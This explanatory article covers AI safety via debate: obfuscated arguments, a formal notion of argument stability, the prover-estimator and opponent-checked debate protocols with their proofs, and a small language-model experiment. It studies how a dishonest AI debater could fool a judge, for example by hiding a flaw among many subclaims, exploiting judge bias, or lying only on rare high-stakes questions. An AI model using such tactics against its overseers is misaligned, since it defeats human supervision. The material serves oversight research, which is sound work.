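# Can a judge or a debate protocol verify that an argument is stable?

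## Why debate needs stable arguments

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check directly. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In the simplest version, two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making statements to a human judge, who knows less than either of them and picks a winner. Developers would train the systems on the judge's verdicts, in the hope that each system then does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can and pointing out whatever the other has missed.

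Most of the theory concerns a more structured game. One debater, the Prover (Alice), defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims, and the other, the Opponent (Bob), challenges her. The debate moves to one of the subclaims, which Alice splits in turn, and so on until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might go in software review. Alice has written a large change to a codebase. Bob objects that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function through that input, and Bob attacks the step that calls an outside library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the version in production behaves differently from the documented one. A person can check that last point quickly without understanding the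 rest of the change.

Proving anything about such debates requires a rule, called the aggregator, that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) assume a simple rule that everyone accepts before the debate starts. They require it to return the correct answer to the claim whenever the answers to the subclaims are correct. The rule could be a conjunction, where the claim is true if every subclaim is, or a majority vote.

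The number of subclaims at each step is the width q, and the number of steps down to the judge is the depth d. Together they describe a tree with q^d endpoints. For example, Alice's claim that a 1,024-line proof is correct splits into two claims, one for each half of 512 lines. Each of those splits into two claims about 256 lines, and after ten splits each claim covers a single line, so q is 2 and d is 10. A debate follows one path down the tree, so the judge reads only one of the 1,024 lines. Formally, the judge is an oracle, a black box that answers any small question put to it.

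The rules of a debate should guarantee soundness, meaning that a false answer does not win however Alice defends it, and completeness, meaning that a true answer can win however Bob attacks it. Neither is worth much alone. For example, a judge who rejected every argument would satisfy soundness but not completeness. Irving, Christiano and Amodei obtained both for PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. But they assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the Opponent always knows which subclaim is false.

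### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises because real debaters have limits. A dishonest Alice can split a false claim so that only one or very few of the subclaims are wrong and neither debater can tell which. Bob may be certain that her conclusion is false, but he can only say that any particular subclaim has a small chance of being wrong. If the 1,024-line proof has a single bad line and he picks a line at random, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Otherwise the judge sees a correct line and rules for Alice. Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in debates between human players, and they illustrate it with the unknown prime factors of a large number, RSA-2048. Banning such arguments would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can also be long chains in which any one error would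 be fatal.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. A random search would do so if the argument is small, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is correct unless it contains many flaws. Stability is one way to make this second condition precise.

### The definition

Let z be the list of correct answers to the q subclaims at some step, and let f be the combining rule, so that f(z) is the correct conclusion. Now suppose somebody is unsure of the answers, or mistaken about them, and replace z with a random list Z. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the step ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε and for every joint distribution of Z:

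if P(Zᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for each subclaim i, then P(f(Z) ≠ f(z)) ≤ ρε.

If each subclaim answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ (rho) is the stability limit. A lower ρ is better.

The condition limits how often each answer is wrong but not how the errors are correlated, so they may be independent or all occur together. This means ρ cannot fall below 1, except in the trivial case where no change to the subclaims would alter the conclusion. If reversing some set of answers flips the conclusion, the only errors could be that the whole set is wrong together with probability ε. Each answer would then be wrong with probability at most ε, and the conclusion would be wrong with probability ε.

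The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently. It limited the error in each subclaim conditional on the answers to the earlier ones, which keeps errors from clustering, and it required errors to shrink on the way up to the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, roughly described a stable argument as one in which 90% confidence in each subclaim warrants 95% confidence in the main claim. Under the present definition no argument can guarantee that, because the errors might all occur together 10% of the time. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors for the July 2026 revision, found that the old definition had led to an error in the main theorem, and they fixed it. Earlier discussions of stability use the old definition.

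### Three cases

Suppose first that a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and that 60 of 90 papers support it. To overturn the majority, at least 15 of those 60 must be wrong, which would leave 45, exactly half. If each paper is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong papers among the 60 is at most 60ε, so the chance that 15 or more are wrong is at most 60ε/15 = 4ε. An adversary can reach this bound by corrupting a random 15 of the 60 with probability 4ε, since each paper then goes wrong with probability 4ε × 1/4 = ε. So ρ = 4. The number of papers hardly affects this, and ρ is still 4 with 9,000 papers and the same two-thirds in favour.

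Now suppose 50 of 99 papers support the claim. If one of the 50 is wrong, the vote reverses. With probability 50ε, the adversary corrupts one of them, chosen at random, so each paper is again wrong with probability ε. No adversary can make the conclusion wrong with higher probability, because the chance that at least one of the 50 papers is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Hence ρ = 50. If each paper has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong every time.

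A conjunction of q true steps works the same way. An error on any one step ruins the conclusion, and the adversary can spread his errors over all q steps, so ρ = q. Clustering is not really the issue here, since with 99 steps and a 1% error rate, independent errors already spoil the conclusion 63% of the time, compared with 99% in the worst case.

The value of ρ depends on both the rule and the answers. The two voting cases use the same majority rule and differ only in the margin. A conjunction is fragile when the verdict is "all the steps hold", but when three steps are false, a judge would have to misjudge all three to reach the wrong verdict, and ρ drops to 1. Testing the answers one at a time isn't enough. With 51 papers out of 99 in favour, no single error changes the outcome, but any two errors among the 51 do, and ρ is still 25.5. Researchers call a set of answers a sensitive block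 if reversing all of them together reverses the conclusion. In general, one finds ρ, which is known as fractional block sensitivity, by solving a linear program over these blocks.

Because the definition allows any pattern of dependence, we can apply it again at each level, so an error rate of ε at the judge's end becomes at most ρ^d × ε at the top of a tree with d levels. With two-thirds majorities among 90 subclaims and three levels, the factor is 4³ = 64, although the tree has 729,000 endpoints. An error rate of one in a thousand at the bottom then makes the top claim wrong at most 6.4% of the time. The bound is much worse for the 1,024-line proof. Each split has only two parts, so ρ is 2, but ten levels give a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This is the same factor as if Alice had laid out all the lines at once, so splitting the proof into shorter chains doesn't make it less fragile.

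The value of ρ matters to both debaters. Suppose Alice lists 60 of 90 papers as supporting her claim, when in fact the majority do not support it. At least 15 of the 60 must then be false entries. As Li and colleagues point out for this kind of vote, Bob can pick a listed paper at random and catch a false entry with probability at least 1/4, even if he doesn't know which entries are false. His chance may be only 1/50 against a list of 50 out of 99, and 1/q against a conjunction of q steps. In each case, this minimum is 1/ρ.

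An honest Alice needs stability too. If she offers a correct proof of 100 steps, Bob, as the estimator, must give the probability that each step is correct. He can insist that the theorem is false by claiming that exactly one step fails and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He then gives every step a probability of 99%. These probabilities are consistent with his false verdict, and whichever step Alice picks for the judge, Bob is off by only one percentage point. With the two-thirds majority, he could not hide his error this way, because to be sure that the conclusion is false, he would have to be wrong by at least 25 points about some paper, and Alice could challenge him on that paper before the judge. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability for completeness. Their soundness guarantee, which holds on average over questions and not for each one, does not require stability.

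### What "verifying stability" can mean

The question of whether stability can be verified can mean three different things, and people who disagree about it are often answering different questions.

The narrowest question is whether the combining rule tolerates errors at the answers Alice has claimed. Checking this requires only the rule and her list of answers. A claimed vote of 60 to 30 has ρ = 4 even if Alice invented half the papers. The definition above uses the correct answers, so the value calculated from her claims is sure to match the value for the correct answers only if she is honest. If she lied, the calculation still gives a lower limit on how much she must have lied. Scientists do something similar in a meta-analysis when they drop one study at a time to see whether the overall result survives, though this can fail to detect an unstable result, as the vote of 51 out of 99 shows.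 The calculation cannot establish that the papers, even if everyone reads them correctly, have any bearing on the claim. Li and colleagues assume that humans can easily confirm that they do.

The judge's reliability also depends on whether the errors in the evidence share a cause. Suppose he has 101 pieces of evidence for a true conclusion, and each has a one in five chance of misleading him. If the errors are independent, a majority vote among the pieces is wrong less than once in a billion times. If all the pieces rest on the same bad dataset, the vote is wrong one time in five, no better than a single piece. Under the worst arrangement of errors, it is wrong nearly two times in five. The voting rule is the same in all three cases, with a ρ of about 2, so the judge can't tell which case he is in by inspecting the rule.

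This question was central under the 2025 definition. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that enough independent evidence for each of the judge's small questions makes a stable argument possible, using a majority-vote construction that goes back to John von Neumann. They then asked whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if their truth-values are independent, and left that question open. The revised definition relies less on independence, because a bound of ρε holds even if every error has a common cause. But the bound is useful only when ε is already small, and a flaw that runs through a whole literature makes ε large for every paper at once. Low ρ cannot replace independence, which would let weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong conclusion.

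A final issue is whether the question under debate has a stable argument at all. Alice needs only one, so if her first decomposition is fragile, she can look for another. Finding a stable one shows that one exists, but a failed search doesn't show that none does. She must also be able to answer the subclaims. Irving pointed out in a comment on the 2025 post that without this requirement, one could re-encode any problem algebraically so that it had plenty of redundant evidence, and requiring stability would exclude nothing. For some problems, every decomposition that Alice can find and answer may be fragile, in which case she can lose even though she is right.

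Nobody has established how common such problems are. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that their work does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In a reply to their post, Beth Barnes thought it was easy to find things a debater could know without having a compact and stable argument for them, such as what a system learns about translation without supervision. She added that such cases might be rare, and that the honest players in her own experiments might have built more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

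## The view that the rules can make a stability check unnecessary

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which nobody has to check whether an argument is stable. An honest Alice with a stable argument can always score at least a certain minimum. Against a good enough Bob, a dishonest Alice falls short of that minimum on average, even if her argument is fragile and neither debater can find the flaw. Nobody rejects fragile arguments, but an Alice who relies on one has no guarantee of reaching the minimum, which gives her a reason to look for a stable one.

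In this protocol, Bob only states how likely the various answers are, and Alice has to find fault with his probabilities. Earlier versions required him to pick out the false subclaim, which may be impossible if the argument is obfuscated. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob can give Alice's claims low probabilities, and he wins because she has no reliable way to show that any particular one is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review, where a reviewer often can't find a bug by reading but can usually tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts.

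### How the debate runs

Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A computer then draws a yes or a no at random with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is again the depth of the tree and ρ is a stability limit that the designers choose in advance. Each later round goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
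2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability distribution over all 2^q possible lists of answers to the subclaims. This settles how likely he thinks each subclaim is, and also how far he thinks they stand or fall together.
4. The computer draws one list from Bob's distribution, and the combining rule turns it into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she earns the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the weight of the round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
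5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round starts from Bob's probability for it.

At the bottom of the tree, the judge's answer replaces the random draw. The weight is 1/ρ^d in the first round and is multiplied by ρ in each later round, reaching 1 when the judge answers. Bob loses whatever Alice earns.

Every round before the last tests whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. If he calls a claim improbable but gives high probabilities to subclaims that would establish it, Alice can gain from the inconsistency. He can avoid this by lowering his probabilities for the subclaims too, but then he carries the error down the tree, towards a judge who knows the answer and a round with a larger weight.

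Take the vote in which 60 of 90 papers support a claim, so that ρ is 4, and suppose there is only one split before the judge. The possible payments have weights of 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Alice is honest and plays well, she earns the following amounts against three different Bobs:

| What Bob does | Opening draw | Consistency round | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
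| Denies the claim but is right about the papers | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Denies the claim and spreads matching errors over the papers | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the third case, Alice sends the judge a paper on which Bob is off by 25 points, the smallest error he can manage in this vote. He loses four times as much by lying as by telling the truth.

Under the same rules, Alice does worse with the correct 100-step proof. When Bob denies the theorem and hides his error by giving each step a 99% probability, she earns nothing until the judge confirms a step, which pays her 0.01. That is less than a sixth of the minimum for a stable argument. Against this Bob, she would have earned more by giving the false answer, because she would have collected the opening payment of 0.0625.

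### Why an honest Alice reaches the minimum

The completeness proof follows Bob's errors down the tree. Let e_k be the distance between the truth and Bob's probability for the claim under debate when k splits remain before the judge. An honest Alice always names the direction of his error correctly and moves to the subclaim on which he is furthest off. This means that none of his probabilities for the subclaims is off by more than e_(k−1). If the argument is stable, the verdict drawn from his distribution is then wrong with probability at most ρ × e_(k−1), so in that round Alice earns on average at least

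(e_k − ρ × e_(k−1)) / ρ^k = e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1).

This can be negative, because Bob can make Alice lose a round by lying more about the subclaims than he did about the claim. But the amount subtracted in each round is added back in the next, so when we sum over the rounds, everything cancels except the first and last terms. The last term is −e_0, and the judge's answer gives Alice e_0, which cancels it. This leaves e_d/ρ^d, where e_d is Bob's error on the original question. The opening draw adds (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1) on average. Since ρ is at least 1, the total is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however Bob plays and however much computing power he has.

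The proof uses stability only to bound the drawn verdict, and no one has to verify stability during the debate. The designers express the requirement through the rate at which the rewards grow. Brown-Cohen and Irving noted of the 2025 version that choosing this rate implicitly forces Alice to make arguments with a certain level of stability.

The protocol removes the need to check each argument, but to choose ρ, the designers still need some idea of how stable honest arguments tend to be across the whole range of questions on which they will train the debaters. If they set ρ too low, an honest Alice loses her guarantee on many questions. If they set it high enough to cover the 100-step proof, the minimum in a debate with one split drops from 1/16 to 1/10,000.

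### Why a dishonest Alice falls short

The soundness theorem states that for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most

(her rate of correct answers) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an allowance that can be as small as one likes, provided Bob has enough computing power. For example, if Alice answers 70% of questions correctly, she gets at most 70% of the minimum that an honest Alice could earn with stable arguments, plus η. The theorem assumes nothing about the stability of her arguments, or about whether anyone can answer her subclaims.

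The 1,024-line proof with one bad line that neither debater can find shows how this deals with obfuscation. Bob says that the theorem is certainly false and that the error is equally likely to be in either half, so he gives each half a 50% chance of being correct. When Alice moves to one of the halves, he gives each of its two quarters 75%, and so on down to a single line, to which he gives 1,023/1,024. If Alice says that this is too low, she is right 1,023 times out of 1,024 and gains 1/1,024 each time, but she loses 1,023/1,024 the one time she has landed on the bad line. Her average gain is zero, as it is if she says "too high". In the earlier kind of debate, she would almost always have won with the same argument.

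In that example, Bob's ignorance has a simple form that he can state directly. The general proof shows that he can find suitable probabilities for any argument Alice might make by constructing a distribution that she can't tell from the truth, meaning that any test built from her own behaviour gives nearly the same average result on answers drawn from Bob's distribution as on the true answers.

The construction starts from an arbitrary guess and searches for a test that tells the two apart by more than a small amount δ. If it finds one, it shifts Bob's probabilities in the direction that reduces the difference, adjusts them so they still add up to 1, and repeats the search. This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard machine learning method for making repeated small corrections. Known results about this method limit how many corrections it can make before no such test remains.

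Given such a Bob, the proof limits Alice's reward by first replacing the answers that the computer draws from Bob's distribution with the true answers. This changes her average reward in the round by at most δ, because otherwise the reward itself would be a test that distinguishes the drawn answers from the true ones. The combining rule now returns the truth about the current claim, so Alice gains only if she can tell in which direction Bob was wrong about that claim one round earlier. That would also be a successful test, so it adds at most another δ. She therefore gains at most 2δ in each round. The opening draw gives her at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times her rate of correct answers, plus δ. All the δ terms add up to η.

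No one could run this construction, because every correction compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which the debate is supposed to find. The proof uses it to show that a Bob of limited size exists. Training would have to find him, or someone as good, by other means. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau raised the possibility that a result of this kind is too weak to matter in practice.

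### How large Bob has to be

In the 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob can be a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question. A circuit is a network of elementary steps, and each step in this one may consult Alice's strategy. They therefore measure the computing power Bob needs relative to Alice's, so if she needs a thousand times as much to make her argument, he does too. The factor d² arises because the rounds must share the allowance η.

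The exponential term arises because Bob has to write down a distribution over 2^q possible lists of answers. With three subclaims per step, 2^(3q) is 512. With ten it is about a billion, and with the 90 papers it is roughly 2 × 10^81. If q grew with the question, Bob might need more computing power than working through the entire argument would take. The theorem therefore requires q to be constant.

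This restricts the protocol more than it may seem to. A vote among 90 papers has a comfortable ρ of 4, but the bound doesn't help if the debate gives Bob all 90 in a single step. An efficient Bob may still exist for that vote, because the proof gives only an upper limit on the size he needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether there is a matching lower limit.

The allowance η must also be smaller than the minimum 1/ρ^(d+1), or it would hide the difference between an honest Alice and a dishonest one. So 1/η² must exceed ρ^(2d+2). For the 1,024-line proof, with ρ = 2 and ten splits, that is more than four million, before counting the other factors. By this bound, reading every line would take less work. The protocol saves work only for long arguments whose ρ is small compared with the number of subclaims.

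### The correction of 2026

In the 2025 version, Bob gave his probabilities one subclaim at a time, each conditional on randomly drawn answers to the earlier subclaims. The old definition of stability applied only if these probabilities were nearly right for every possible sequence of earlier answers. But a debate produces only one sequence, and Alice can look for Bob's errors only along that one.

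Suppose, for example, all the subclaims are true, but Bob says there is a 10% chance that they are all false together. In nine debates out of ten, the first subclaim is drawn as true, and Bob then correctly gives every remaining subclaim 100%. The only error Alice sees is his 90% on the first subclaim, which is ten points too low. In the tenth debate, the first subclaim is drawn as false, and he gives all the others 0%. If Alice has seen only the first kind of debate, she can't conclude that his conditional probabilities are nearly right everywhere, which the old definition required.

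The revision defines stability by marginal probabilities instead. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall probability in Bob's distribution, regardless of what happens to the others, and in this example it is 90% for each subclaim. Bob now hands over the whole distribution, so Alice can compare every marginal probability with the truth without depending on a lucky draw. She therefore checks exactly the errors that the new definition limits.

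The change also allows arguments that the old rules excluded. Beth Barnes pointed out in 2025 that requiring errors to shrink on the way up the tree ruled out any structure in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Under the revised theorem, errors may grow by a factor of ρ at each level, because the rewards grow at the same rate. The 1,024-line proof now qualifies with ρ = 2, but the guaranteed minimum is then only 1/2,048, which gives the debaters very little to learn from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had warned about a gap this small in the 2025 version.

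For arguments that were already stable, the revised rules let rewards grow more slowly from round to round. The old completeness proof relied on a single reward large enough to outweigh everything Alice might have lost before it, so rewards had to grow steeply. With a tolerance of ten points per subclaim and errors that halve at each level, each round had to count 80 times as much as the one before. In the new proof, the gains and losses cancel, so each round needs to count only ρ times as much as the one before, where ρ is 4 for a two-thirds majority.

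### What the guarantees leave out

The soundness guarantee holds only on average over questions. In the example with one bad line, suppose that Alice always sends the judge to line 500 and that the error in this proof is in line 700. Her payoff is then 1/1,024, twice the honest minimum, even though she is defending a false theorem. This strategy lowers her payoff only on other questions, where line 500 is the bad one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that payoffs are only imperfectly correlated with correctness on any single question. They argue that this is good enough for training, which responds to averages, and in 2025 they believed that a guarantee of this kind was the best available. Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, have since proved a guarantee that holds for each question separately, but in their protocol Bob checks stability.

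An average also gives Alice little reason to be honest on rare questions. If she lies on one question in a hundred, under the theorem she loses only about 1% of the minimum. That may be acceptable when all errors are about equally bad, but it does little to protect against a system that is honest except when a lie would do great damage.

Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this order by arguing that an honest Alice can reach the minimum against any Bob. Their method of constructing Bob, however, plays a given Alice against herself, so it can't begin until her strategy is fixed. Li and colleagues consider Bob's dependence on Alice a weakness, because a Bob who does well against one Alice may do badly against the next. They expect training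 to be more stable when each player has a strategy that is best whatever the other does.

The proof also assumes that Bob can use whatever Alice knows. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the two debaters have the same heuristics in the model, as they would if they were copies of one AI system. He thought that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can see her reasoning or her context. He conceded that this would fail if Alice were stronger or very different, and that she could then steer the argument in ways Bob couldn't answer.

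Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to doubt any claim with an unpleasant tone. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could phrase them in a way that makes the judge's answers contradict one another. Bob would then have to disagree with the judge or with himself, and she would collect either way. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. In his view, debate is a faster way to get the result of exploring every branch of an argument with human judgments, and that result may itself be bad if people are biased. He thought that other protocols might tolerate some kinds of bias.

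For some true answers, Alice can't find a sufficiently stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving think this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because Alice fails to get credit for the truth but doesn't gain by lying. Barnes objects that the original problem was to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving also qualify their claim about safety. If Alice makes her argument stable by taking votes over many pieces of evidence, someone has to know that the pieces are independent, and the protocol doesn't check this.

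### Alice's payoff as a sign of success

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that Alice's average payoff can show whether training worked, even if nobody checks stability. If she knows the answers to her subclaims and her arguments are stable, she can reach an average of 1/ρ^(d+1). The soundness bound implies that an Alice who reaches this threshold must be right at least 1 − η × ρ^(d+1) of the time, which is about 95% with ρ = 4, three splits and η = 0.0002. If she can't find stable arguments or can't answer her own subclaims, an honest strategy may fail to reach the threshold, and the low payoff serves as a warning.

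However, whether a high payoff indicates true answers depends on Bob. By the theorem, some Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's payoff low, but training may produce a worse one. If Bob gives every claim a probability of 100%, Alice can answer yes to every question, collect the whole opening payment, and say "about right" from then on. She then earns exactly 1/ρ^(d+1), even if all her answers are false. To infer true answers from a high payoff, the developers would need evidence that no Bob of the required size could push it much lower. They could freeze Alice and train new Bobs against her, but if the new Bobs failed to lower her payoff, it might only mean that the training was poor.

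A low payoff is safer to act on but harder to interpret. It can mean that Alice lies, that her arguments are too fragile for the chosen ρ, or that she doesn't know enough to answer her own subclaims. The payoff is also an average over all the questions, so it can't show which of her arguments were stable.

### A test with language models

Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* what they call the first complete test of the protocol with language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Both debaters started as copies of the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used versions with 3 and 8 billion. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained Bob after every batch of debates to bring his probabilities closer to the judge's answers,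 and updated Alice by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate he gave nearly every subclaim a probability close to 50%, although he had access to the passage. Alice's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and she hardly changed from her starting model. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The theorems don't apply in that situation, because they assume that correct answers to the subclaims determine the answer to the claim.

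Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the protocol. They do conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, meaning that ordinary training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that exists in theory. Their experiment supports this only weakly. The models were very small, the debates were shallow, and the largest model took four days to get through 120 rounds of training. The game also differed from the one in the theorems. As they describe it, Alice chose a subclaim but didn't have to say in which direction Bob was wrong, and Bob learned to match the judge's answers instead of trying to minimize Alice's reward.

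The experiment also did not test stability. Guan and Hou had the judge check each final subclaim several times and took a majority vote, which they describe as reflecting the stability requirement. Repeated checks reduce random noise in the judge's answer, but they don't change how sensitive the claim is to the subclaims above that level. Guan and Hou also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the results can't show whether the protocol works against obfuscation.

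Brown-Cohen and Irving had warned that the protocol as written might be too restrictive for practical training, and suggested that experimenters keep its main features and adapt the rest. Guan and Hou propose working in stages. They would first make the judge's answers reliable, then train Bob alone until his probabilities are accurate, then train both debaters together, and only then test them on deep arguments with hidden flaws.

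## The view that the opponent can check stability during the debate

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice answers her own subclaims, and Bob computes how fragile her argument is at those answers. If it is more fragile than the rules allow, she loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with odds from the same computation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it. Bob gives no probabilities of his own, so nobody has to train him to give good ones. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice. His part is so mechanical that the judge might be able to play it with a computer.

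### Computing the sensitivity

Bob's computation is a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum subject to limits on other sums. For example, the rule that a regulator should approve a drug if it is safe and at least two of three trials succeeded has four subclaims. Suppose Alice claims that the drug is safe and that all three trials succeeded. Her conclusion reverses if she is wrong about safety or about any two trials. The smallest sensitive blocks are therefore safety alone and the three pairs of trials, and every other sensitive block contains one of these.

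The program gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. It makes the total weight as large as possible, while the blocks that contain any one subclaim may weigh at most 1 together:

maximize Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_(B containing i) w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

The maximum total weight is the fractional block sensitivity at Alice's answers. It equals the stability limit ρ because the weights describe the worst adversary. If this adversary reverses block B with probability ε × w_B, each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ε times the total weight. In the drug example, safety can have a weight of 1. Each trial belongs to two pairs, so each of the three pairs can have a weight of 1/2. The total is 1 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5.

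Every linear program of this kind has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual here puts weights t_i on the subclaims instead of the blocks. It makes their total as small as possible, while every sensitive block must contain a weight of at least 1:

minimize Σ_i t_i, subject to t_i ≥ 0 and Σ_(i in B) t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Safety is a sensitive block by itself, so it needs a weight of 1. Any two trials must weigh at least 1 together, and the smallest weights that achieve this are 1/2 each. The total is again 2.5. Neither answer can be improved, because for any permitted choice of weights,

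Σ_B w_B ≤ Σ_B w_B × (Σ_(i in B) t_i) = Σ_i t_i × (Σ_(B containing i) w_B) ≤ Σ_i t_i.

Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight in the dual, here 40% for safety and 20% for each trial. If Alice is wrong about safety, or about two of the trials, he finds an error 40% of the time. If he picked each of the four subclaims with equal probability, he would find a false safety claim only 25% of the time.

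The sensitivity and the weights change with Alice's answers, even though the rule stays the same:

| Alice's answers | Her conclusion | Smallest sensitive blocks | Weights (safety; trials 1, 2, 3) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe; all three trials succeeded | Approve | Safety; any two trials | 1; ½, ½, ½ | 2.5 |
| Safe; trials 1 and 2 succeeded, trial 3 failed | Approve | Safety; trial 1; trial 2 | 1; 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
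| Unsafe; all three trials succeeded | Do not approve | Safety | 1; 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

When Alice admits that trial 3 failed, her conclusion depends on each of her other three answers. Bob ignores trial 3, because an error there would only strengthen the case for approval. When she argues that the drug is unsafe, her conclusion can be false only if the drug is safe, so Bob always challenges the subclaim that it is unsafe.

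### How the debate runs

The designers fix the combining rule and the limit ρ in advance. Alice answers the question, and then each of the d levels goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. If the combining rule does not turn her answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual at her answers. If the total weight is more than ρ, she loses.
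3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. At the next level, Alice defends the answer she has just given to it.

At the bottom, the judge answers the remaining claim, and Alice wins if his answer matches hers.

The combining rule may also reject a split outright if people can't easily confirm that the subclaims settle the claim. Alice then loses, even if the split was valid. Li and colleagues accept this as long as the rule allows most of the obviously valid splits.

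By the completeness theorem, an honest Alice wins with certainty if she can find a tree of splits in which every step has sensitivity at most ρ at the true answers, and can answer every subclaim in it. Her answers then combine correctly, pass Bob's check and agree with the judge. She only has to build the part of the tree that the debate visits. With three levels of 90 subclaims, she answers 270 subclaims in a debate, although the full tree has 729,000 endpoints.

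### Why Bob finds a false answer

Suppose Alice is defending a false conclusion and her split has passed the check. Let z be her list of answers, g the list of correct answers, and B the set of subclaims on which the two lists differ. Reversing her answers on B turns z into g. The combining rule gives her false conclusion when applied to z. It gives the true conclusion when applied to g, because it is always right when the answers to the subclaims are right. So reversing her answers on B reverses the conclusion, which makes B a sensitive block at z.

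The dual gave every sensitive block a weight of at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ. Therefore

P(Bob picks a subclaim in B) = Σ_(i in B) t_i / Σ_i t_i ≥ 1/ρ.

Bob doesn't know which block B is. He doesn't need to, because his weights cover every block that it could be.

If he picks a subclaim in B, Alice has to defend a false answer at the next level, where the same argument applies. The probability is at least 1/ρ^d that, after d levels, she has either already lost or faces the judge with a false answer. This is the soundness theorem, and it holds for any strategy Alice uses.

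For two-thirds majorities among 90 subclaims and three levels, this probability is 1/64. A single debate will usually miss the lie, so the judge has to repeat the debate. The chance that Alice survives N debates is at most (1 − 1/ρ^d)^N, which falls below one in a thousand after 439 debates. Each debate takes at most one answer from the judge, so he answers at most 439 questions instead of 729,000. Changing her argument between debates doesn't help her, since the bound applies to each debate regardless of what happened in the others. In general, O(ρ^d log n) repetitions are enough to catch a false answer with probability at least 1 − 1/poly(n), where n is the length of the question and poly(n) is any chosen power of n.

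Repeating the debate doesn't save the judge any work when the argument is a long conjunction. For the 1,024-line proof, with ρ = 2 and ten splits, Bob finds a single bad line in one debate in 1,024. The judge would need about 7,000 debates for the same confidence, so he would do better to read every line.

### Why Alice's own answers are enough

Bob computes the sensitivity from the answers that Alice claims, which may be false. She could invent answers that make her argument look stable, but doing so exposes her to the random draw.

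Suppose that only 49 of 99 papers support a claim, and Alice wants to argue that a majority do. Her smallest lie is to say that 50 support it, which takes one false entry. But a vote of 50 out of 99 has a sensitivity of 50, so if the limit is 4, she loses before Bob picks an entry. To pass the check, she has to claim at least 66 supporting papers, which makes at least 17 of those entries false. Bob's random pick from the 66 is then false at least 26% of the time.

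Li and colleagues point out that their Bob only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to choose subclaims that matter to the outcome. In *AI safety via debate*, by contrast, Bob had to work out which subclaim was false, and obfuscated arguments can make that infeasible.

However, the check gives the same result for an honest Alice and a lying one if they submit the same list. If 50 of the 99 papers really support the claim, an honest Alice who says so loses as quickly as the liar.

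### Mistakes by the judge and by Alice

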